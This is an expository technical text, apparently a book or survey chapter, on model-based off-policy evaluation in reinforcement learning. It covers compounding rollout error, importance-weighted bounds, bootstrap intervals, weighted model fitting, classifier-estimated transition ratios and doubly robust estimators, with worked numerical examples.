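In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Gottesman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a bound for systems without randomness. Let L be the largest factor by which one real step can stretch the distance between two states, and let ε be the model's one-step prediction error. Then

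gap after t steps ≤ L · (gap after t−1 steps) + ε

With ε = 0.01, the gap after 50 steps is at most 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. The effect of each error fades in a stable system but can grow exponentially in an unstable one.

In practice, the model's one-step error ε grows once the simulated states drift away from the logged ones, because the model then has to predict in places where it had no training data. The usual held-out test doesn't measure this growth, because it starts every prediction from a real logged state.

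*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports that, on simulated control tasks, the errors of an ordinary one-step network grew rapidly as the predictions got longer. A diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise, had less of this problem when it produced several future steps at once. It also generalised well, especially for actions not too far from the training data. The survey *World Models* reports a 44% gain in the performance of policies trained with another multi-step diffusion model over one-step models, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of evaluation. Training can also avoid long rollouts by starting short ones from real states. The same survey describes a method that begins with single-step rollouts and gradually extends them to 25 steps. Evaluation has less freedom to use short rollouts, because a policy's return includes the rewards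 from the whole run.

### Copying real transitions where the log has them

Gottesman and colleagues limit compounding error by using real transitions for as much of the rollout as possible. They combine a *parametric* model, such as a neural network, which can predict from any state and action, with a *nonparametric* model, which finds the logged transition with the same action and the nearest starting state and copies its next state and reward. Copying is accurate where the log is dense, because its error is at most L times the distance to that logged state.

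The method compares two estimated errors at every step, although the paper summarises it as using the parametric model only where the log has no similar transition. The estimated error for copying a logged transition is the distance to the nearest logged state multiplied by a value of L computed from nearby transitions. For the parametric model, it is the largest error on nearby logged transitions with the same action. If the log contains nothing nearby, the method uses the parametric model, assuming that it will extrapolate better.

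In their first example, an agent crosses a map against a wind that strengthens towards the top, and loses 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The target policy's true value is −40. A parametric model that leaves out the wind gives −18. Copying alone gives minus infinity, because the simulated agent gets stuck where the target policy leaves the logged paths and never reaches the goal. The combination gives −31, which is closer but still too optimistic, because it uses the parametric model in the gap between the logged paths.

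Choosing the more accurate model at each step can give a worse estimate than using either model alone. In a second example, this greedy rule chose a model with no error on the first step, but that step led into a region where both models were poor. The final error was 39.5, compared with 32.5 and 39 for the individual models. Gottesman and colleagues therefore also used a planning algorithm to choose the sequence of models with the smallest bound on the total error. That sequence had a small error at the start but reached a region with good data, and the final error fell to 17. In this example, though, the planner was given the true errors of both reward models.

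The improvements were smaller in two medical simulators. For cancer treatment, the relative error was 0.019 with planning and 0.021 with the parametric model alone, against 0.22 for a doubly robust estimator. For HIV treatment, the corresponding errors were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.99. Most of the advantage over the doubly robust estimator therefore came from using a model at all, and every method was far off in the HIV task. That task also showed that more realistic trajectories don't always give more accurate value estimates. The distance measure counted every component of the patient's state equally, although one mattered much more for the reward.

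### Measuring the bias with importance weights

Hanna and colleagues use importance weights to estimate the model's error where the target policy goes. They start from the probability of a whole trajectory under the target policy, which is p_e(τ) in the world and p̂_e(τ) in the model. If these two distributions are close, the average returns must be close too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_e/p̂_e) over trajectories from the target policy, measures how far apart they are. The log contains no trajectories from that policy, so the bound reweights those it has:

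|Ĵ(π_e) − J(π_e)| ≤ 2√2 · G_max · √( E_log[ w(τ) · log( p_e(τ) / p̂_e(τ) ) ] )

Here w(τ) is the product of action ratios from the previous section and G_max is the largest possible return. The policy's probabilities appear in both p_e and p̂_e and cancel, leaving the starting-state term and the product of the transition ratios P/P̂. The logarithm of this product is a sum over steps, so the bound adds up the model's error at each logged step, weighted by the action ratios up to that point.

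The analyst doesn't know P, but can replace log(P/P̂) with −log P̂, the ordinary training loss. When the states are discrete, this can only make the bound larger. The analyst can therefore check the model by computing its importance-weighted loss on held-out trajectories and seeing whether it is still low. A model with a low unweighted loss but a high weighted loss is likely to estimate the target policy's value poorly. The variance of the weights makes this check unreliable over long horizons.

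The bound is too weak to serve as a guarantee. It is smaller than the largest possible return only if the total divergence is below 1/8. Over 100 steps, that is an average of 0.00125 per step. A Gaussian model of a single variable would exceed this if its mean were wrong by more than 5% of a standard deviation. The bound would be halved by a sharper version of the inequality in the proof, but would still scale with the largest possible return. Hanna and colleagues had hoped to make their estimates safe by subtracting such a bound, but concluded that this would lose the advantage of using a model.

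### Bootstrap intervals

Instead, they built approximate confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which treats the log as if it were the whole population and draws new logs from it. Each new log consists of n trajectories drawn at random, with repetition allowed, from the n in the original. The procedure draws 2,000 such logs, fits a model to each, evaluates the target policy in each model and sorts the results. The 100th smallest estimate is an approximate 95% lower bound on the policy's value.

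For "always take B1" in the earlier example, this gives a useful warning. If each new log contains five B1 episodes, the number of successes in them varies from zero to five, and the lower bound on the value is 0.2. The original estimate was 0.6, but the true value is 0.3, which is above the bound. The method fails for the machine whose log contains no breakdown. None of the 2,000 new logs can contain a breakdown either, so every fitted model gives a value of 100 and the lower bound is 100, about twice the true value.

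Hanna and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The behaviour policy acted at random, and the target policy reached the top in about 35 steps. Over 400 repetitions, the model-based lower bound needed less data than importance-sampling bounds to come close to the true value. It was too high much less often than the permitted 5% of the time, although with only two trajectories any of the methods could exceed that rate. The bound was rarely too high partly because the model assumed that the car stayed where it was whenever the log had no data. Since every step has a reward of −1, this lowered the estimates.

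The second task, CliffWorld, has continuous movement and simple linear dynamics. With a linear model, which can represent these dynamics exactly, the lower bound became tight quickly. With a polynomial model that left out the linear terms, the bound soon settled at a value that was too low, even as the log grew. Resampling can't reveal this kind of error, because every new log leads to nearly the same wrong model. Here the error happened to make the bound conservative, but Hanna and colleagues warn that a wrong model can also make it too high.

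They recommend model-based intervals mainly for cases where the target policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy is unknown, and where importance sampling works badly or not at all. But the weighted check of the model is also hardest to carry out in these cases.

### Comparisons with other evaluators

Zhang and colleagues provided the strongest early evidence for model-based evaluation on harder control tasks. They used *autoregressive* dynamics models, which predict the components of the next state one at a time, and compared them with other evaluators on nine tasks from RL Unplugged, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. The target policies came from four learning algorithms with varied settings. Each evaluator estimated the policies' values, and the main score was the rank correlation between the estimated and true values, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about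 0 for a random one. One of the other evaluators, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a network to predict the target policy's return from each state and action, without a dynamics model.

| Evaluator | Median of nine tasks | Humanoid running | Turning an object with a finger | Inserting a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.91 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Occupancy ratios (DICE) | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
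| Doubly robust | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Standard dynamics model | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Autoregressive dynamics model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | −0.33 |

The autoregressive models also had the best median on the other two scores, the absolute error and the loss from picking the five policies with the highest estimates. One fitted autoregressive model can also evaluate any number of policies, while fitted Q-evaluation needs a new network for each.

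The medians hide large differences between tasks. On ball insertion, the autoregressive model ranked the policies worse than random, although it predicted held-out transitions better than the standard model did. Zhang and colleagues compared held-out likelihood with evaluation accuracy for 96 models on each of four tasks. Models with very good likelihood generally evaluated policies accurately, but among the poorer models, likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy. This fits the formula for the value error, because likelihood on the logged data doesn't measure the model's errors on the states and actions the target policy visits.

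The importance sampling results also need some caution. The weights used estimated behaviour policies, and some target policies were deterministic, so the experimenters added a little noise to make the ratios computable. None of the four learning algorithms had trained its policies inside the dynamics models under test, so the comparison doesn't show how well these models would rank policies selected for scoring highly in them.

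### Later models

Researchers have since moved towards models that predict more at once. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) addresses a different weakness, that estimates can change with the network's random starting weights. Its model compresses states into a smaller representation and combines the predictions of several output networks.

*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model on short pieces of logged trajectories. The model generates one piece at a time, starting each from the last state of the one before. If a piece covers ten steps, a run of 1,000 steps needs 100 linked predictions instead of 1,000. To imitate the target policy, the method steers generation towards actions that are likely under π_e and away from those that are likely under π_b, which applies the action ratios during generation instead of afterwards.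 Full-strength steering can produce physically impossible trajectories, so in practice the method weakens the push away from π_b, which introduces some bias. Goli and colleagues report substantially better accuracy and ranking than recent competitors, but they tested on D4RL and OpenAI Gym tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from RL Unplugged.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language-model agents that use websites and other text-based tools. At each step of its system, ADWM, the agent chooses an action in text, and the model generates the entire next observation at once instead of word by word. This prevents an early wrong word from causing errors later in the same observation, although errors can still accumulate from one observation to the next.

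ADWM also steers its predictions towards the target agent, but it leaves out the division by π_b because the behaviour policy is unknown. With the full action ratios, the future ratios average to 1 whatever the next observation is, so they have no effect on it. Without π_b, the steering favours pages after which the logged actions are ones the target agent would be likely to take, even though a real website's next page doesn't depend on which agent will read it. In a simple test by Goli and colleagues, leaving out π_b pulled the simulated trajectories back towards those of the behaviour policy. ADWM's developers report accurate rankings of agents on several benchmarks, which is possible even with this bias if it affects the agents similarly.

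## Reweighting the model itself

An analyst can also apply weights to the dynamics model, either when fitting it or when running it. Weighted fitting gives more influence to the logged transitions that matter most for the target policy. Weighted simulation keeps the fitted model P̂ unchanged and reweights its rollouts to correct for the difference between P̂ and the true dynamics P.

### Weighting the transitions in the fit

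Maximum likelihood counts every logged transition equally. To make the model more accurate where the target policy goes, the analyst can put a weight on each term of the training loss:

ℓ_w(θ) = −Σ w(s,a) · log P̂_θ(s′|s,a)

The ideal weight is the occupancy ratio, d_e(s,a)/d_log(s,a), but this is hard to estimate from the log. Hishinuma and Senda (2021), in *Weighted model estimation for offline model-based reinforcement learning*, replace the numerator with the policy's occupancy in the learned simulator, d̂_e(s,a). They call this ratio the "artificial" weight and the true ratio the "natural" weight. The artificial weight is easier to estimate because the analyst can collect as many samples as needed by running the target policy in the simulator.

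This looks circular, since a model that is wrong about where the policy goes will produce the wrong weights. The justification is that the formula for the value error also holds with the model and the world exchanged, so that the occupancy comes from the model and the values come from the world. From this version Hishinuma and Senda derive

|Ĵ(π_e) − J(π_e)| ≤ B · √( E_log[ w(s,a) · c(s,a) ] − h_min )

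where c(s,a) is the model's expected negative log-likelihood after s and a, h_min is the lowest entropy (a measure of randomness) of any true next-state distribution, and B = √2 · γ · r_max/(1−γ)², with r_max the largest possible reward. The expectation under the root is the weighted training loss, so reducing the loss reduces the bound. The bound is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, B is about 14,000, while no policy's value can exceed 100. It also requires the log to cover everywhere the policy goes in the simulator.

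The analyst first fits the model without weights, then runs the target policy in it, estimates the weights, refits the model with them and repeats. The full algorithm also accounts for how a change in the model changes the weights, which requires a separate value function for every parameter of the model. That is impractical for a large network, so a simplified version treats the weights as fixed within each round, but it loses the convergence guarantee. To keep the fit stable, the analyst can raise the weights to a power α between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting.

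Hishinuma and Senda first tried the method on a pendulum that the target policy swings from hanging down to upright. A random policy generated the logged data, and the model was a small network with eight units in each layer. The target policy's true value was −15.7. The unweighted model estimated it at −80.7 because it predicted that the pendulum would never swing up. The weighted model estimated it at −17.8. The network was too small to predict well everywhere, so weighting helped by improving its predictions along the path of the swing.

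The improvement was less clear when they searched for policies using twelve logs from D4RL, a public collection of simulated robot data. With α = 0.2, the average score was higher than without weighting for eight logs and lower for four, usually by less than the spread between runs. For one log from a two-legged walker, weighting raised the score from 59.5 to 108.2. The unweighted model had predicted the first movement poorly, and the robot fell in two of the five runs. For another log from the same robot, weighting lowered the score from 81.7 to 60.7, and the robot fell in two runs with weighting. Hishinuma and Senda count only one clear improvement among the twelve. They suggest that the pendulum task required interpolation between logged states, whereas the robot tasks required extrapolation beyond them.

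Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, used the true occupancy ratio again, partly because long rollouts in an inaccurate model could distort the artificial weights. They estimated the ratio from the log with a balance equation. Their method alternates between refitting the model and improving the policy. Its average score over sixteen D4RL logs was 83.8, compared with 44.2 for Hishinuma and Senda's method, but the two also differ in how they train the policy. Running the same method with an unweighted model is a better test of the weights, and this version generally did worse in all three groups of tasks. The difference was largest in the mazes, where a good policy has to join pieces of different logged paths and therefore visits states in very different proportions from the log.

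The quality of the estimated ratios also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced their estimator with DualDICE, the weights gradually concentrated on very small and very large values, and the policies were generally worse. Their own estimator is proven to converge only for finite problems in which the target policy is close to the behaviour policy.

### When the weights make no difference

Weighting the fit doesn't correct the estimate for action B1, which succeeded in three of five logged tries although its true success probability is 0.3. A table of counts estimates probabilities separately for each state and action, and the weight multiplies all the counts for a given pair equally. The estimate for B1 is therefore 3w/5w = 0.6 for any weight w. Weights matter only when the model can't fit every part of the log well at once, as with the small pendulum network.

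Weighting can make such a compromise worse. Suppose the analyst assumes that all ten rare actions have the same probability of success, and that the other nine succeeded in 12 of their 45 tries. The unweighted fit pools all 50 tries and gives the correct value, 15/50 = 0.3. For the policy "always take B1", the occupancy ratio is 20 for B1 and 0 for everything else, so the weighted fit uses only B1's five tries and gives 0.6 again. Weighting reduces the bias from a wrong assumption, but here the assumption is right, so weighting only discards useful data. If a search chose the policy because of a few lucky transitions, an occupancy-weighted fit will rely even more on those transitions.

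### Training against the worst case

Maximum likelihood penalises any wrong prediction, including predictions that have no effect on future reward. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, start instead from the error in the policy's value. That error is the average of the model's one-step errors in value, weighted by the occupancy ratio. The analyst knows neither the ratio nor, before choosing a model, the value function, so the method considers a whole class of each. Its loss is

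L(w, V, P̂) = E_log[ w(s,a) · ( E[V(ŝ′)] − V(s′) ) ], with ŝ′ drawn from P̂(·|s,a)

and the method chooses the model whose worst loss is smallest:

P̂ = the model that minimises max over w and V of |L(w, V, P̂)|

The term in brackets compares the average value of the model's predicted next state with the value of the next state in the log. A model can have a low loss without reproducing every detail of the next state, as long as it gets these average values right. If the classes include the true occupancy ratio and the policy's value function under every candidate model, the error in the policy's estimated value with unlimited data is at most γ/(1−γ) times the worst loss. The analyst can check the value-function condition by solving each candidate model, but checking the ratio condition would require the true dynamics.

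The method can also prepare a model for policy search, provided the ratios include those of the truly best policy and of the best policy in each candidate model. This requirement is weaker than accuracy for every possible policy, but it still covers the policies that a search would choose because of the model's errors. The bound on the loss from searching is then twice the bound for evaluation.

Voloshin and colleagues found a conflict between evaluation and search in a simple one-dimensional control problem. None of the candidate models included the randomness of the real system. One had the correct average dynamics, and a search in it would have found the best policy. With a larger set of candidates, the method chose a different model, which estimated the target policy's value more accurately by making up for the missing randomness. But a search in that model would have given a worse policy.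 When they enlarged the class of ratios, the method had to be accurate for more policies, and it chose a model that was better for search.

On a cart-pole balancing task, the method's evaluation error was nearly ten times smaller than that of maximum likelihood. Voloshin and colleagues also used it to find policies for an inverted pendulum, adding a penalty for entering states where four fitted models disagreed. It did well even with few logged trajectories, when models fitted by maximum likelihood or another value-based loss led to policies worse than the behaviour policy. The researchers suspect that these models were overconfident outside the logged data and that the policy search exploited this.

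For a table of counts, they proved that the method gives the same model as maximum likelihood, even when the log is small. The running example shows why. If w is zero except for B1, and V is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, the loss is proportional to the model's success probability minus 0.6, so only a probability of 0.6 brings it to zero. The method optimizes for the worst case over ratios and value functions, but it doesn't account for chance in the results of the five tries.

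### Choosing where to simulate

Occupancy ratios can also determine which simulated transitions a policy trains on. *SimuDICE* (Brita, Bongers and Oliehoek, 2024) samples a state-action pair for the simulator more often if the pair is more frequent under the current policy than in the log, and also if the log contains many examples of it. In three small grid worlds, with logs of 500 steps each, this did at least as well as uniform sampling and often needed half as many simulated steps.

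This changes how often the simulator makes each prediction but not the prediction itself. Their model always returns the most frequent next state in the log, so after B1 it would predict the good state every time. Correcting a simulated outcome requires a weight that compares P̂ with P.

### The transition ratio

Suppose the analyst has fitted a model and run the target policy in it. A rollout's probability is p_e(τ) in the world and p̂_e(τ) in the model. As in the bound that Hanna and colleagues derived, the target policy's probabilities cancel. So do those of the starting states if the rollouts start from the true distribution, which leaves only the dynamics:

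p_e(τ) / p̂_e(τ) = [P(s₁|s₀,a₀) / P̂(s₁|s₀,a₀)] · [P(s₂|s₁,a₁) / P̂(s₂|s₁,a₁)] · …

Simulated trajectories can be reweighted to correct for errors in the model. The weight for each trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the true transition probability divided by the model's. The policy terms cancel because the simulation already follows the policy being evaluated, unlike with logged trajectories, where the dynamics cancel and the policy ratios remain. Multiplying each simulated return by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, if the ratios are exact and the model can produce every outcome that is possible in the real world.

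For B1, the model's success probability is 0.6 and the true one is 0.3. A simulated success should have a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and a simulated failure a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.75 × 0 = 0.3, which matches the true probability.

These weights use the true probability, which the analyst doesn't know. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. For each logged transition (s, a, s′), they draw another next state ŝ′ from the model, using the same s and a. The classifier D then learns to output the probability that a transition is real. With equal numbers of real and simulated transitions, the best possible classifier outputs

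D(s,a,s′) = P(s′|s,a) / [ P(s′|s,a) + P̂(s′|s,a) ]

and therefore

D / (1 − D) = P(s′|s,a) / P̂(s′|s,a)

An output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and an output of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.25. Both transitions must use the same s and a, or the ratio would also reflect differences in which states and actions the two data sets contain. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works even when the model's probabilities can't be computed.

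The classifier has no information about B1 beyond its training data. If its real examples are the same five tries, the ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1 for success and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for failure, and the estimate stays at 0.6. A classifier can find where the model fails to match the log, but it can't detect that the log is unrepresentative. Correcting the estimate for B1 would take new tries of B1, which the analyst could simply add to the log before refitting the model.

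The method is more useful when the model is too simple for the data. A Gaussian model of a car that swerves either left or right predicts that the car will often end up in between. A classifier can learn from the log that this almost never happens, without modeling the two outcomes itself.

### Tests of classifier-based weights

Grover and colleagues evaluated policies on three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The target policies had trained for a million steps and the behaviour policies for half as long. Each rollout lasted 100 steps. They took the classifier's real transitions from the behaviour policy's log, which they also used to train the dynamics model, and they mention no held-out portion in their description of the experiment. The table shows the true value of each target policy and the two estimates.

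| Task | True value | Model alone | Model with transition ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 |

Grover and colleagues report that weighting halved the root-mean-square error across the three tasks. The correction was large for Swimmer, although it turned an overestimate into an underestimate. For HumanoidStandup, whose state has 376 components, the weighted estimate was still about a third too low, and its standard error rose from 28 to 375. Because the weights were self-normalised, the estimates are biased even if the classifier is perfect, unlike the estimate in the derivation.

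They also tried weighting each step's reward by only that step's ratio, without multiplying by the earlier ratios. This gave better estimates for HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup but a worse one for Swimmer. The improvement is hard to explain, because a single step's ratio can't correct for earlier errors that led the rollout into the wrong states.

Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of classifier to choose actions. At each step, their planner generates random sequences of actions, simulates each one and multiplies its rewards by the transition ratios up to that point. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest estimate. After every round of driving, they added the new real trajectories to their data set and retrained both the model and the classifier on it. Unlike an analyst with a fixed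 log, they had real data about the actions the planner chose.

Haghgoo and colleagues also changed how they fitted the model. Once weights correct the rollouts, the model no longer has to be unbiased, so it can be chosen to reduce the variance of the estimate. If returns can't be negative, the variance is lowest when the simulator produces each trajectory in proportion to its true probability times its return. They approximate this by multiplying each trajectory's log-likelihood by its return. For B1, only the three successes would count, and the model would predict success every time. With the true ratio of 0.3/1 = 0.3, every rollout would give exactly the right value. With a ratio estimated from the five tries, the value would be 0.6, and with no ratio it would be 1. This way of fitting deliberately makes the model overestimate returns, and relies on the classifier to correct them.

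The experiments used two driving tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the first, a fast car on an icy road may swerve to either side. In the second, an oncoming car at an intersection turns left or right at random. The table shows average returns after ten rounds, over three runs, for a Gaussian model and for a mixture model that can represent several separate outcomes.

| Method | Icy road, Gaussian | Icy road, mixture | Intersection, Gaussian | Intersection, mixture |
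|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, no ratios | 0.71 | 5.34 | 62.67 | 29.58 |
| Return-weighted fit only | 0.86 | 4.55 | 31.40 | 31.30 |
| Transition ratios only | 4.88 | 3.30 | 87.79 | 60.18 |
| Both | 2.32 | 7.94 | 46.76 | 97.72 |

Transition ratios alone raised the return in three of the four settings. The relative gain was largest for the Gaussian model on the icy road, as expected, because that model can't represent swerving in two directions. At the intersection, the return-weighted fit halved the Gaussian model's return when no classifier was used to correct the model. With only three runs, some of these differences may be due to chance. The standard error for the ordinary Gaussian model at the intersection was 22.

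### Limits of the correction

The model must be able to produce everything that can happen in the world, or at least everything that affects the return. A model learned from the log of the earlier machine, which contains no breakdown, doesn't meet this requirement. If a breakdown also cost 1,000 in repairs, no weighting of the simulated runs could include that cost, because none of them contains a breakdown. It is easier to correct a model that produces outcomes the world can't, because those outcomes should get a weight of zero.

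The weights also multiply over the steps. If every step of a 20-step rollout had the same error as B1, the average squared weight would be 1.375 per step and about 580 for the whole rollout, so 10,000 rollouts would have an effective sample size of about 17. Simulated rollouts take little compute, so the analyst can often make up for this by running more of them, which isn't possible with logged trajectories. But more rollouts don't reduce the classifier's errors, which multiply too. If each estimated ratio is 2% too high, the weight after 100 steps is about seven times too high. Self-normalising would cancel an error that was the same for all rollouts, but not one that varied between them.

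A third problem is that we can't learn anything about the dynamics where the log has no data. The classifier trains on logged states and actions, but a rollout may drift away from them. The classifier then has no real transitions for comparison, so its output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a classifier differently.

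That 2026 paper describes a method that stops a rollout when its transitions no longer resemble real ones, instead of weighting them. The classifier has a separate category for simulated transitions, so a rollout that has drifted too far doesn't get a misleading middling score. Stopping early avoids training on the least reliable predictions but gives no information about what would have happened next.

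Other methods avoid multiplying ratios by changing how they use simulated data in training. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) describes one, DARC, which uses classifiers to adjust the simulated rewards. The paper's own method keeps all the simulated transitions and uses real ones to correct their bias when it estimates the policy's value. It collects those real transitions from the environment, so it doesn't suit an analyst who has only logged data.

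### The ratio in PPO and GRPO

Policy training inside a simulator often involves another importance weight, which is easy to confuse with the transition ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that draws a batch of rollouts and then makes several small updates to the policy. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

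ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch. It multiplies ρ by the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average from that state. To discourage large changes, it also *clips* the ratio, so that an update gains nothing from moving ρ beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the same ratio, but computes the advantage by comparing each rollout's score with the scores of other rollouts from the same starting point.

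Suppose the old policy chose B1 with probability 0.05 and an update raises this to 0.06. The ratio is 1.2, so each B1 rollout in the batch counts 1.2 times. This corrects for the change in policy but not for the simulator's error, which still makes B1 worth 0.6 instead of 0.3. Clipping removes the incentive to go above 0.06 with this batch, but the next batch starts from 0.06 and can raise the probability again. Clipping therefore slows the move towards B1 but doesn't prevent it. The same applies when engineers use GRPO to train robot policies inside video models.

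The four ratios correct different mismatches:

| Ratio | Formula | What it weights | Mismatch it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio | π_e(a\|s) / π_b(a\|s) | Logged actions | The target policy chooses actions with different probabilities from the behaviour policy |
| Occupancy ratio | d_e(s,a) / d_log(s,a) | Logged steps, or terms in the model's training loss | The target policy visits states and actions in different proportions from the log |
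| Transition ratio | P(s′\|s,a) / P̂(s′\|s,a) | Simulated transitions | The model gives next states different probabilities from the world |
| New-to-old policy ratio (PPO and GRPO) | π_new(a\|s) / π_old(a\|s) | Actions in recent rollouts | The policy has changed since it produced the rollouts; the simulator's errors remain |

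## Combining a model with importance weights

A fitted model's estimates vary little but can stay wrong no matter how much data is logged, while weighted returns are right on average but can be too noisy to use. An analyst can combine the two by starting with the model's estimate and using weighted real data only to estimate and correct its error. When the model is nearly right, the weights multiply smaller errors and so add less noise.

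In this role the model's prediction is a *control variate*. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average of a noisy quantity X and knows the average of a related quantity Y. For any constant λ, X − λ·(Y − E[Y]) has the same average as X, because Y − E[Y] averages to zero. With the best λ, its variance is (1 − c²) times that of X, where c is the correlation between X and Y, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%.

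### The doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended an estimator of this kind from one-step problems to longer ones. In the one-step version, Q̂(s,a) is the model's estimate of the return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · Q̂(s,a) is its estimate for the target policy. With ρ for the action ratio, each logged episode gives the estimate

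V̂(s) + ρ · (r − Q̂(s,a))

and the analyst averages these over the log. Under the behaviour policy, the average of ρ · Q̂(s,a) is Σ_a π_b(a|s) · [π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] · Q̂(s,a), which is V̂(s). The model's two contributions therefore cancel, leaving the average of ρ · r, the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. The result is unbiased even if the model is completely wrong, as long as the action probabilities are correct and the log covers the target policy's actions.

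The model values the policy "always take B1" at 0.6, but its true value is 0.3. The analyst also has fresh episodes from the same behaviour policy. An episode without B1 has a ratio of 0 and gives an estimate of 0.6. A B1 success gives 0.6 + 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8.6, and a B1 failure gives 0.6 + 20 × (0 − 0.6) = −11.4. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.95, 0.015 and 0.035, so the average estimate is 0.57 + 0.129 − 0.399 = 0.3, which is the true value.

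On average, the fresh data correct the model's estimate of 0.6 to the true value of 0.3, but the variance per episode is 5.91, the same as for ordinary importance sampling. If the model's value for B1 is q, the variance is 4.2 + 19 · (q − 0.3)². Ordinary importance sampling is the case q = 0, and 0 is as far from 0.3 as 0.6 is. A correct model would reduce the variance to 4.2, while a model with q = 0.9 would raise it to 11.04. With 100 fresh episodes, the standard error is 0.24 with the wrong model and 0.20 with the correct one, too large in either case to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6 reliably. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,360 episodes with the wrong model and 1,680 with the correct one.

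The correction must use fresh episodes. In the original log, B1 had three successes and two failures, so the model's errors add up to 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0 and the estimate stays at 0.6. Jiang and Li therefore require that neither the model nor the target policy depends on the episodes used for the correction. The model and the policy may depend on each other, so an analyst can fit a model to one part of the log, use that model to search for the best policy, and still get an unbiased estimate of that policy's value from the other part.

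If the policy was fixed in advance, the analyst can use the whole log both to fit the model and to correct it. One way is to split the log in half, fit a model to each half, correct each model with the other half, and average the two results. This isn't valid if the policy came from a search that used the whole log, because both halves then influenced the choice.

The correction also cannot fix the model's errors on actions missing from the log. In the earlier example, the target policy chooses equally between A and C, but the behaviour policy never takes C. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.25 + 0.5 · Q̂(C). It replaces the zero that importance sampling in effect used for C with the model's guess, which no logged episode can correct.

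### Longer trajectories

For longer problems, Jiang and Li treat each step as a one-step problem whose reward is the immediate reward plus the estimate for the rest of the trajectory. The calculation works backwards from the end, where the estimate is zero:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t))

The estimate for the whole trajectory is V₀. To see that it is unbiased, suppose the expected value of V_{t+1} is V(s_{t+1}). Then ρ_t · (r_t + γV_{t+1}) averages to V(s_t), because the ratio corrects for the choice of action, while ρ_t · Q̂(s_t,a_t) averages to V̂(s_t) and cancels the first term of V_t. So the expected value of V_t is V(s_t), and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

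Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimator without the recursion. With w₀:ₜ for the product of the action ratios up to step t, it is

V₀ = V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ · w₀:ₜ · [ r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ]

The first term is the model's estimate. Each bracket compares the model's predicted value with the reward and next state in the log. If the rewards are known, the bracket averages to −γ · e(s,a), where e is the model's one-step error in units of value. The exact formula for Ĵ(π_e) − J(π_e) adds up these errors along the target policy's path, so the weighted sum estimates the model's bias with the sign reversed. Estimating this sum requires only real next states, not the true P.

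A good model removes only some of the noise. If nothing in the environment is random and the model is perfect, every bracket is zero and a single trajectory gives the exact value, however large its weight. Random rewards and transitions make the brackets vary even when the model is perfect, and the weights multiply that variation. In the earlier 20-step problem with a deterministic target policy, if the last reward has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the estimate from 10,000 trajectories has a standard error of about 1 even with a perfect model.

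Jiang and Li proved that some of this noise is unavoidable without further assumptions. In problems where the state is the entire history and the reward comes at the end, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q̂. The problem is easier if the states are assumed to be Markov. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the product of action ratios with the occupancy ratio, and its estimator is accurate if either the occupancy ratio or the value estimate is accurate.

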